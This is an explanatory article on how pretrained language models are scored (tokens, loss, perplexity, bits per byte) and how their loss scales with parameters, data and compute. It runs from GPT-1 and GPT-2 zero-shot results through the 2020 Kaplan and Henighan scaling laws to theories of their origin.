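# Scaling and few-shot behaviour of pretrained large language models

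## What a pretrained language model is and how its predictions are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Developers train the models in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they run the network over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it to predict each next piece better. Post-training covers all later training and turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

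A pretrained language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, the amount of training text and the computation. Without further training, the model can also do many tasks that nobody trained it for, if a user describes the task or shows it a few examples. Both of these surprising findings depend on how researchers measure text, error and computation.

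### Tokens and the transformer

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Before training, developers build a vocabulary of tokens by running an algorithm over sample text. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. The program that splits text into tokens is called the tokenizer. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) works through a short passage about unicorns in the Andes. Most words in the passage are single tokens, but "unicorns" is split into "unic" and "orns", and "Andes" into "And" and "es".

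GPT-2 and its successors are decoder-only transformers. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two steps. The first, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, using weights that the network computes afresh for each text. The second transforms each token's numbers separately. No position uses information from later tokens, so the network can make a prediction at every position of a text in one pass. After the last layer, it produces a score for each entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes the network's parameters, which are the numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers.

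After the words "the unicorns spoke perfect", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 65% to "English", 18% to "Spanish" and 2% to "Latin". To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining minimises the loss, which for a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all the tokens of the text. The loss on a token is 0 nats if its probability was 1, 0.69 nats if it was one half, and 6.9 nats if it was one in a thousand, so a confident mistake raises the loss a lot. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on batch after batch of text.

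Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", with whole words as tokens, the first word given, and invented probabilities for the rest:

| Next token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| sat | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| mat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The negative log probabilities of the five tokens add up to 7.60, and dividing by five gives a loss of 1.52. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 4.6, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1 in 2,000, and the natural logarithm of 2,000 is also 7.60. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

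This quantity has several names. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it for "I really like chocolate" and calls it the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent, since each determines the other. They look different on a chart, though, because a fall of 0.1 in the loss cuts perplexity by about a tenth, whatever the starting loss.

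On real text, the loss varies widely from token to token. Skeptric ran the largest GPT-2 on the unicorn passage and got a total of 136.7 nats over 47 predictions, an average loss of 2.9 nats per prediction and a perplexity of 18. Guessing uniformly at random from the vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257. The first "unic" had a probability of 0.04% and a loss of 7.9 nats. The second had a probability of 31% and a loss of 1.2 nats, when the attention step could use the earlier mention. "Orns" added almost nothing to the total either time.

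The total loss on a passage is also approximately the length of the file a model can compress it into. Dividing the 136.7 nats by ln 2 gives 197 bits, and arithmetic coding can store the passage in very nearly that space, compared with 231 bytes (1,848 bits) as plain text, provided the decoder has the same model. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor.

### Why two losses are hard to compare

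Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a second model also gives the cat sentence a probability of 1 in 2,000, but its tokenizer splits the same five words into ten tokens, its loss is 0.76 and its perplexity 2.1, even though it predicted the sentence no better than the first model. For this reason, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, warned that some of the constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's recent chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

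The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The five scored words and the spaces before them take up 19 bytes, so both models score 0.58 bits per byte. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) consider scoring per byte only a partial remedy, because the vocabulary also determines which sequences a model can spread its probability over. In *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures loss on 546 kinds of English text and code, they prefer to give all the models the same vocabulary where they can.

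Bits per byte does not correct for the choice of test text. In the GPT-2 results that Skeptric reproduces, the largest model has a perplexity of 17.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles and 35.8 on a set of newspaper articles from 1989. Magnusson and colleagues found that a single model had a perplexity of 391,171 on the academic papers in one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of papers in another. They warn that the way collectors processed the files can cause such gaps, even without any difference in the writing. Leakage is another problem, because a model that has trained on the test text will look better than it is. Brown and colleagues left out four standard tests for GPT-3 because its training data contained all of the Wikipedia text in them.

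A fair comparison therefore needs to test every model on the same text, which none of them has trained on, and correct for the tokenizer. Ivanov made such a comparison of 19 models with downloadable parameters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using web pages, code and miscellaneous text that postdated the models' training data. Scores on these three mixes of datasets correlated strongly, though scores on single datasets agreed less well. So the choice of text seems to affect models' scores much more than their ranking, at least when each test draws on several sources.

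### Training compute

Researchers write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A simple rule connects them. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss depends on each parameter. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because it has to compute gradients both for the parameters and for the intermediate values between layers, and each of those jobs is about as large as the forward pass. The total is 6N operations per token, and over the whole run

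C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues use the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 3,640 days, or about ten years.

The rule omits the computation used to compare tokens with one another in the attention step, which was typically less than 10% of the total for the models Brown and colleagues analysed. It also assumes that every parameter acts on every token. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N has to be the number of active parameters.

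### Power laws and irreducible loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from N, D or C. The simplest kind is a power law, such as

L = (a/N)^α

where a and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log a − α log N. On a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, this is a straight line that falls with slope α. Equal ratios of N always buy equal ratios of L. For models with ample data, Kaplan and colleagues measured an α of about 0.076, which means that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by some 5%. At that rate it would take a model about nine thousand times as large to halve the loss. A straight line on such a chart is easy to extend, and it can hide how costly each further step is.

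No such line can run all the way to zero. What people write is only partly predictable from what came before: after "My sister was born in", even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over many towns. The loss that such a predictor would still have is the irreducible loss. Formulas that allow for it add a constant floor, E:

L = E + (a/N)^α

Suppose E is 1.5 and a larger model reduces the loss from 2.5 to 2.0. The loss has fallen by a fifth, but the avoidable part has halved, from 1.0 to 0.5. When both axes are logarithmic, the loss curve levels off towards E, but subtracting E from the loss makes it straight again. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they infer it from the bend in their data. Their estimate depends on the formula they choose and the range they measure, and it differs from one test text to another. Kaplan and colleagues included no term for E in their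 2020 formulas. They wrote that performance would have to level off before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

### Base models, post-training and prompts

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as on an exam sheet. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Raschka writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on the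 reinforcement learning stage. Two assistants built from the same base model therefore share its pretraining loss, however much they differ in use.

There are two ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset and so changes the parameters. By the count of Brown and colleagues, it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Prompting leaves the parameters as they are and changes only the text that the model has to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples:

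```
Translate English to French.
bread =>
```

A few-shot prompt puts several worked examples before the case to be solved:

```
Translate English to French.
water => eau
dog => chien
house => maison
bread =>
```

With one example it would be a one-shot prompt. In every case the model predicts what comes next, as it did in pretraining, and it succeeds if "pain" is the most likely continuation. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer, usually averaged per token so that long answers were not at a disadvantage.

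In-context learning means getting better at a task through what is in the prompt. Examples can help by showing the form of the answer as well as its content. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" might not know what to put in it. Their terms are now standard, but earlier work used them differently. Skeptric notes that the 2019 GPT-2 paper also counted prompts with examples as zero-shot, because no training took place.

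## Zero-shot transfer before GPT-3, 2017–2019

Around 2017, researchers who wanted a program to translate text or classify film reviews collected labelled examples of that one task, trained a network to imitate them, and tested it on further examples from the same collection. Many systems started from word vectors learned from unlabelled text, which encode each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, but they had to learn nearly everything else from the labels. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) argued that general language systems could not emerge from work on a single dataset, task and metric at a time. They recast ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, as questions about a passage and trained one network on all ten, though each task still had its own labelled dataset.

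### Power laws before large language models

Researchers widely expected more data to help. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured by how much. Working at the Chinese search company Baidu, they took strong existing models from four fields and trained them on subsets of the data, each roughly twice as large as the one before. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest error on a fixed validation set. The runs used about 50 years of GPU time. In every field the error followed a power law,

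ε = α m^β

where m is the amount of training data and β is a negative exponent that sets the steepness of the curve. The last column below extends each trend to the point where the error would be half as large:

| Field | Measure | β | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong labels | −0.31 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.30 | 10 times |
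| Translation | wrong tokens | −0.13 | 220 times |
| Language modelling by character | loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling by word | loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 four times the data would halve the error. Language modelling had the flattest and most regular curves, and two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent for word prediction. Across the study, a better design lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. The best model size grew more slowly than the data, with ten times the text requiring about five times the parameters.

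Hestness and colleagues sketched a curve of error against training data that is flat at both ends. With very little data a model can only guess, and with enough data it reaches the irreducible error, though none of their real tasks reached that point. On the largest subsets, the language models' error drifted above the power-law line, but retuning the training settings closed most of the gap.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that such studies found a power law in dataset size but gave no way to predict the error of a given model. They also tested each model only on the task it was trained on, so they did not show whether a lower language-modelling loss would help with other tasks.

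### GPT-1: pretrain once, fine-tune for each task

OpenAI's first GPT model, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (June 2018), showed that generative pretraining was useful. Because raw text is abundant and labelled data scarce, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer with 117 million parameters on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task. Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs. OpenAI put the compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 would need nearly 4,000 times as much.

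Earlier systems often added a purpose-built network for each task. Radford and colleagues rearranged the input instead. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, they joined the two with a marker in between, ran them through the pretrained model and fed the result into one new output layer. Three passes over the labelled data were usually enough for fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models set records on 9 of 12 datasets. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5% at choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on reading comprehension questions from school exams. The method did worse than an earlier system on a dataset with only 2,490 examples, so it still depended on labels. But when the team trained the same network on the labels alone, its average score over eight tasks dropped from 74.7 to 59.9. Most of that gap must come from what the network had learned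 by predicting the text of novels.

A short analysis near the end of the paper matters more for later work. Radford and colleagues tried the pretrained model on four tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they appended "very" and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. This got about 80% of the reviews right, compared with 91.3% after fine-tuning. For exam questions, they picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and did worse than a simple baseline that slides a window over the passage. Still, scores on these tests climbed steadily during pretraining, while networks with random parameters did no better than chance. They hypothesised that the model learns to perform tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

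### GPT-2 and WebText

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 without fine-tuning. They wanted training text from as many domains as possible, so that it would contain many kinds of task. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was large enough, but much of it was unintelligible. They therefore relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter pages, and collected every page linked from a post with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of approval. This produced 45 million links from before December 2017. After deduplication and cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totalling 40 GB of text, which they named WebText. They removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it, and filtered out non-English pages.

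OpenAI trained four models on this text, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters in 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The name GPT-2 originally referred only to the largest. OpenAI at first released only the smallest, out of concern about misuse.

GPT-2's tokenizer worked on bytes, so the models could assign a probability to any string and be evaluated on existing language-modelling tests without changes to the tests. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight, without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42, compared with the record of 22. That dataset consists of shuffled sentences, so the text before a sentence doesn't help a model predict it.

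For other tasks, the team wrote a text whose natural continuation would be the answer. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and in the Winograd Schema Challenge it must identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. CoQA consists of conversations about a document. F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how much the words of an output overlap with those of a human answer, summary or translation, on a scale up to 100.

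| Test | Text given to GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Best system of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | passage without its last word | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Winograd schemas | sentence with each candidate in place of the pronoun | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | document, conversation so far, "A:" | 55 F1 | close to 89 F1, supervised |
| News summaries | article, "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 32.8 ROUGE, supervised |
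| French to English | sentence pairs joined by "=", then a new sentence and "=" | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 BLEU, without translated training pairs |
| Natural Questions | sample questions with answers, then a new question | 4.1% | 30–50%, with document search |

GPT-2 beat the LAMBADA record only with a filter that barred common function words. Without the filter, its first choice was right 52.7% of the time, far above the 19% of earlier language models but below the previous record of 59.2%. Many of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, and the filter raised its score to 63.2%. The previous record holder also had help, since it could choose only among words in the passage. People score above 95%.

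On CoQA, GPT-2 equalled or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question–answer pairs. But Radford and colleagues found that it often used crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

GPT-2 summarised articles poorly when prompted with "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" that people often write before a summary. Its continuations looked like summaries but muddled details such as the number of cars in a crash. They scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article (21.0) and ten points lower than its first three sentences (31.6). Without "TL;DR:" the score fell to 15.0, so the cue did move the model towards summarising.

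GPT-2 did even worse at translating into French, scoring 5 BLEU, slightly below what replacing each word with a dictionary equivalent achieved. When translating from French, it could draw on its much better English, but the fluent output hid mistakes. One French sentence was about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again. GPT-2 translated this as "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel".

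GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, a low score even for a system that could not look anything up. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, got 14 out of 100 under the same conditions. The smallest model did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question, which scored 1%. However, GPT-2's probabilities helped indicate which answers were correct, as it was right 63% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

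GPT-2 did best on tests of word prediction and very poorly when it had to write a whole summary or translation. The results for translation, factual questions and CoQA were not zero-shot in today's sense, because the prompts contained worked examples or earlier questions with their answers.

### Why predicting text might teach tasks

Radford and colleagues based their explanation on the training objective. A system for one task has to estimate p(output | input), but a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same paragraph may need to be translated or summarised. McCann and colleagues had shown that the task can be part of the text. A translation example then becomes a single string containing the words "translate to french", an English text and its French version.

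Supervised training on that string would count only the loss on the French part, while pretraining counts the loss on every token. A model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the French tokens as well as possible, so reaching the lowest possible pretraining loss also means reaching the lowest possible supervised loss, without anyone marking which tokens are the answer.

Web pages are not laid out so neatly, but they do contain demonstrations of tasks. In one WebText page, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and that it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model has to translate to predict that last word well. The team speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer and perform such tasks in order to predict text better.

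The argument's weakness is that it concerns a minimum that no real model reaches. In preliminary experiments with neatly formatted strings, large models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than under supervision. Rare tasks are harder still to learn because they contribute very little to the total loss. Radford and colleagues found only about 10 MB of French in their 40 GB of text, roughly one five-hundredth of what researchers then used to learn translation from unpaired texts. GPT-2's poor French is about what one would expect from so little data.

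Later experiments tested the argument by deleting the demonstrations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the training text of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, and found more than 30 million unintentionally included translated sentence pairs. They then trained smaller models with and without the passages containing such pairs, which made up about 0.5% of the training examples. Without those passages, zero-shot translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 for one with 8 billion.

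Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language. Removing every document that mixed the two, about 2% of the total, lowered the translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the documents with parallel translations, a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Putting back the far more numerous documents that mixed languages without translating raised it only to 12.4. All these tests used five examples in the prompt, which evidently could not make up for the translations missing from training. The timing of parallel text in training matters too. In the English–Chinese experiments in *Just Go Parallel* (2025), models given all their parallel text at the start of training lost the ability to translate once that text ran out.

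At around GPT-2's size, translation therefore depends on demonstrations in the training text. The smaller effect at 8 billion parameters suggests that larger models learn more from weaker clues, although Briakou and colleagues' filters probably missed some translations. The evidence for summarising and answering questions is less direct, because a program cannot find and delete those demonstrations as easily. The effect of "TL;DR:" is the best sign that GPT-2 learned a task from the way people write.

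### Overlap with the test data

The good results could also have come from test text appearing in WebText. To check, Radford and colleagues looked for eight-word sequences that the test sets shared with WebText. The overlap averaged 3.2% for common language-modelling test sets, compared with 5.9% between the same test sets and their own official training data.

Overlap between WebText and the test sets raised GPT-2's scores slightly. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on them, which raised its overall F1 by at most one point. WebText contained none of the CoQA questions or answers. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. Only one of the 273 Winograd schemas appeared in WebText in a context that gave away the answer.

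GPT-2 could reproduce text that appeared often in its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText. But copying on that scale cannot explain its test scores, although the check for overlap between training and test data would miss reworded passages.

### Room for larger models

GPT-2 predicted held-out WebText pages about as well as its training pages, whereas a model that had memorised WebText would have done much better on the training pages. Perplexity on both sets fell together as model size increased, and held-out perplexity was still falling when training stopped. GPT-2 therefore underfitted its data, as the 40 GB of text contained regularities that its 1.5 billion parameters had not yet captured. A larger model or a longer training run could be expected to lower the loss even without new text.

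So far, lower loss had gone along with better task performance. From the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest, perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 35 to 8.6, and the share of factual questions answered correctly rose more than fivefold. Radford and colleagues compared this with the curves of Hestness and colleagues, and wrote that their own results were much noisier but suggested similar trends beyond a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) concluded that more compute and data should further improve performance on these tasks, since they are a subset of language modelling.

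Researchers could not tell from the four GPT-2 models, all trained on one dataset, how much a given increase in model size, data or training time would improve performance, or which of the three was best to increase. OpenAI researchers addressed those questions in 2020 by fitting power laws to the loss of transformer language models. The company then trained GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

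## The first scaling laws for language models, 2020

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling measurements that would have required more than the four GPT-2 models. They trained their models on WebText2, an enlarged version of the GPT-2 dataset with added links that Reddit users had posted between January and October 2018. It contained 20.3 million documents, or 22.9 billion tokens, and they reserved 660 million of those tokens for testing.

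The team's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and positions into lists of numbers. When the team included the embeddings in the count, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on total size. When it left them out, models of different depths fell on a single curve.

Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, nearly six passes through the dataset. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, rose for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

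### Three power laws

The loss followed a separate power law in each of three quantities when the other two were ample. The constants in these laws apply to WebText2 and the GPT-2 tokenizer.

| Limiting quantity | Fitted loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

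For the first law, the team trained models of many sizes almost to convergence on the full dataset. For the second, they trained one large model on subsets of the text and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. The third law gives the loss of the best model for each compute budget. The trend in model size (N) covers six orders of magnitude, but the trend in dataset size (D) covers only a little over two.

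Kaplan and colleagues also adjusted the compute law for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. Nearly all the runs used the same batch size. Larger batches let more machines share the work, but above a critical size the extra tokens help little. This critical size roughly doubles with every 13% fall in the loss, so a fixed batch is too large early in training. They therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, which changed the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

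A single formula covers cases where both size and data limit the loss:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

With unlimited data the second term disappears, leaving the law for N, and with an unlimited model only the law for D remains. In between, the larger term mostly determines the loss. The formula predicts a loss of 2.62 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2.2 billion tokens. Ten times as many parameters would lower this only to 2.55, because the model would overfit its small dataset, whereas ten times as much text would lower it to 2.37. The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens. The team calculated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to keep overfitting negligible.

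A transformer's proportions had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with the shape of GPT-2. However, changing the architecture did have an effect. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones, where a longer context should help.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and unfiltered web pages. The loss was higher than on WebText2, but by nearly the same amount at every model size. For example, if one model has a loss of 3.0 on WebText2 and 3.3 on books, a larger model with a loss of 2.5 on WebText2 should have a loss of about 2.8 on books. If a large model partway through training and a smaller one trained to the end had the same loss on WebText2, they also did about equally well on other text.

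### Why the advice was to build larger models

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training as a sum of two terms:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of steps, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach after unlimited training, and the second is what further steps would still remove. Compute is 6 × N × batch size × S, so at a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller S. At the best N, a slight increase lowers the first term exactly as much as it raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

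0.077 × first term = 0.76 × second term

so the second term should be about a tenth of the first. A developer should stop training while the loss is still 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

To lower the loss further, both terms have to shrink in the same proportion. Because their exponents differ so much, N must then grow as L^−13 and S only as L^−1.3. The critical batch size grows as L^−4.8. Multiplying the three gives compute that grows as roughly L^−19, and therefore an N that grows as about C^0.7. Reading the best model sizes directly from the training runs gave nearly the same answer:

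N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The two exponents add up to one because C ≈ 6ND. With ten times the compute, the best model is 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as large and trains on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as many tokens, and its loss is 11% lower. Nearly all the extra tokens can go into larger batches, so the number of steps barely changes. For a billion times the compute, the same exponents give a model 3.7 million times as large and only 270 times as much data.

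This went against the common practice of training until the loss had nearly stopped falling. The team calculated that their recipe would reach the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute than training that stopped 2% above the final loss. The exact size mattered little, because a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20% more compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

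The weak point was the training procedure. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that short runs might work better with a higher learning rate, which they had not tried. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected their advice, recommending much more training data.

The formulas also contradicted each other at large scale. If the data grows only as C^0.27, the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, but the compute law predicts C^−0.05. The two predictions cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. At least one law had to fail by that point. The crossing was far beyond the models in the study, but GPT-3 used over a third of that compute later the same year. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has learned everything reliable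 that text contains, and that 1.7 might be close to the irreducible loss of language.

### Images, video and mathematics

Many of the same researchers next tested whether the laws applied only to language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, as well as short videos, images with captions and computer-generated mathematics problems. In most of these domains the curves visibly flattened, so the researchers fitted a power law plus a constant floor. For language, they used the earlier results, including those from GPT-3.

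| Data | Exponent for N | Exponent for C | Floor (nats per token) | Best N grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | 0.048 | none found | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.13 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2.21 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.95 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics, beyond the training problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | C^0.69 |

The floors in the table come from the compute fits. Language has by far the smallest exponents, though part of the gap probably comes from its missing floor. If a curve flattens towards a floor, a fit that leaves the floor out gives too small an exponent. The team was more surprised that the best model size grew at a similar rate for every kind of data, as the last column shows. But they used the same general method as in January, so this agreement could not reveal an error in that method.

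Henighan and colleagues interpreted the floor as the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the data. The loss above the floor is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from errors in the model's probabilities. This interpretation holds only if a large enough transformer could learn the data perfectly. For 8 × 8 images, the floor is about 602 nats per image, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it, so they modelled these images almost perfectly.

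The mathematics results show that a fitted loss floor can be higher than the entropy of the data. Each problem has one correct answer, so its entropy is zero, but the fits on problems harder than the training set levelled off at 0.14 nats for compute and 0.28 nats for model size. These floors must come from the limits of the models or their training.

Small reductions in loss can still be valuable when the loss is near its floor. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their 32 × 32 image models to name the object in a picture. As the models grew, the error rate kept falling along a power law, well beyond the size at which the loss on predicting pixels began to level off.

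### Where the power laws might come from

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their scaling laws, and warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Any theory has to explain why loss follows a power law and why the exponent is so small for language.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a geometric answer. Inputs can differ in thousands of ways, but perhaps only d of them matter for the prediction. The relevant inputs then form a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. A network with N parameters can divide it into about N cells and fit a simple function in each. If the cells have width s, there are s^−d of them. A straight-line fit inside a cell is off by about s², and the loss grows with the square of that error, so

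L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is why progress is slow when d is large.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured d separately from the distances between neighbouring points in each trained network's last hidden layer, and it closely matched 4 divided by the scaling exponent. The two also agreed for a simple image classifier. For language, an exponent of 0.076 requires a d of about 53, but they measured more than 90 in the smallest GPT-2. This does not refute the theory, which allows the loss to fall faster than N^(−4/d) when the data has extra structure, but it does mean that the measured d did not predict the exponent for language. Their method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave a d of only 7 when they took all the points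 from a single passage.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the idea to dataset size, since more examples also cover the manifold more finely. They separated this effect from a simpler one that occurs when the model size N or dataset size D is already ample. Increasing that quantity further mainly reduces random variation, and the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N or 1/D. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), which analyses linear models, both effects are always present. The quantity that limits performance has a small exponent that depends on the data, and only this exponent needs a special explanation, since the other quantity has an exponent of one.

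#### Skills learned in order of frequency

A second theory replaces the smooth surface with a long list of separate skills and facts, called quanta. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network either has learned a quantum or has not, that the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and that networks learn the common quanta first. After a network has learned n quanta, the loss it can still remove is the sum of the remaining shares, which is proportional to n^−α.

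If every item takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn an item, the rarest item it can learn from D examples has n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent should therefore be slightly smaller than the parameter exponent.

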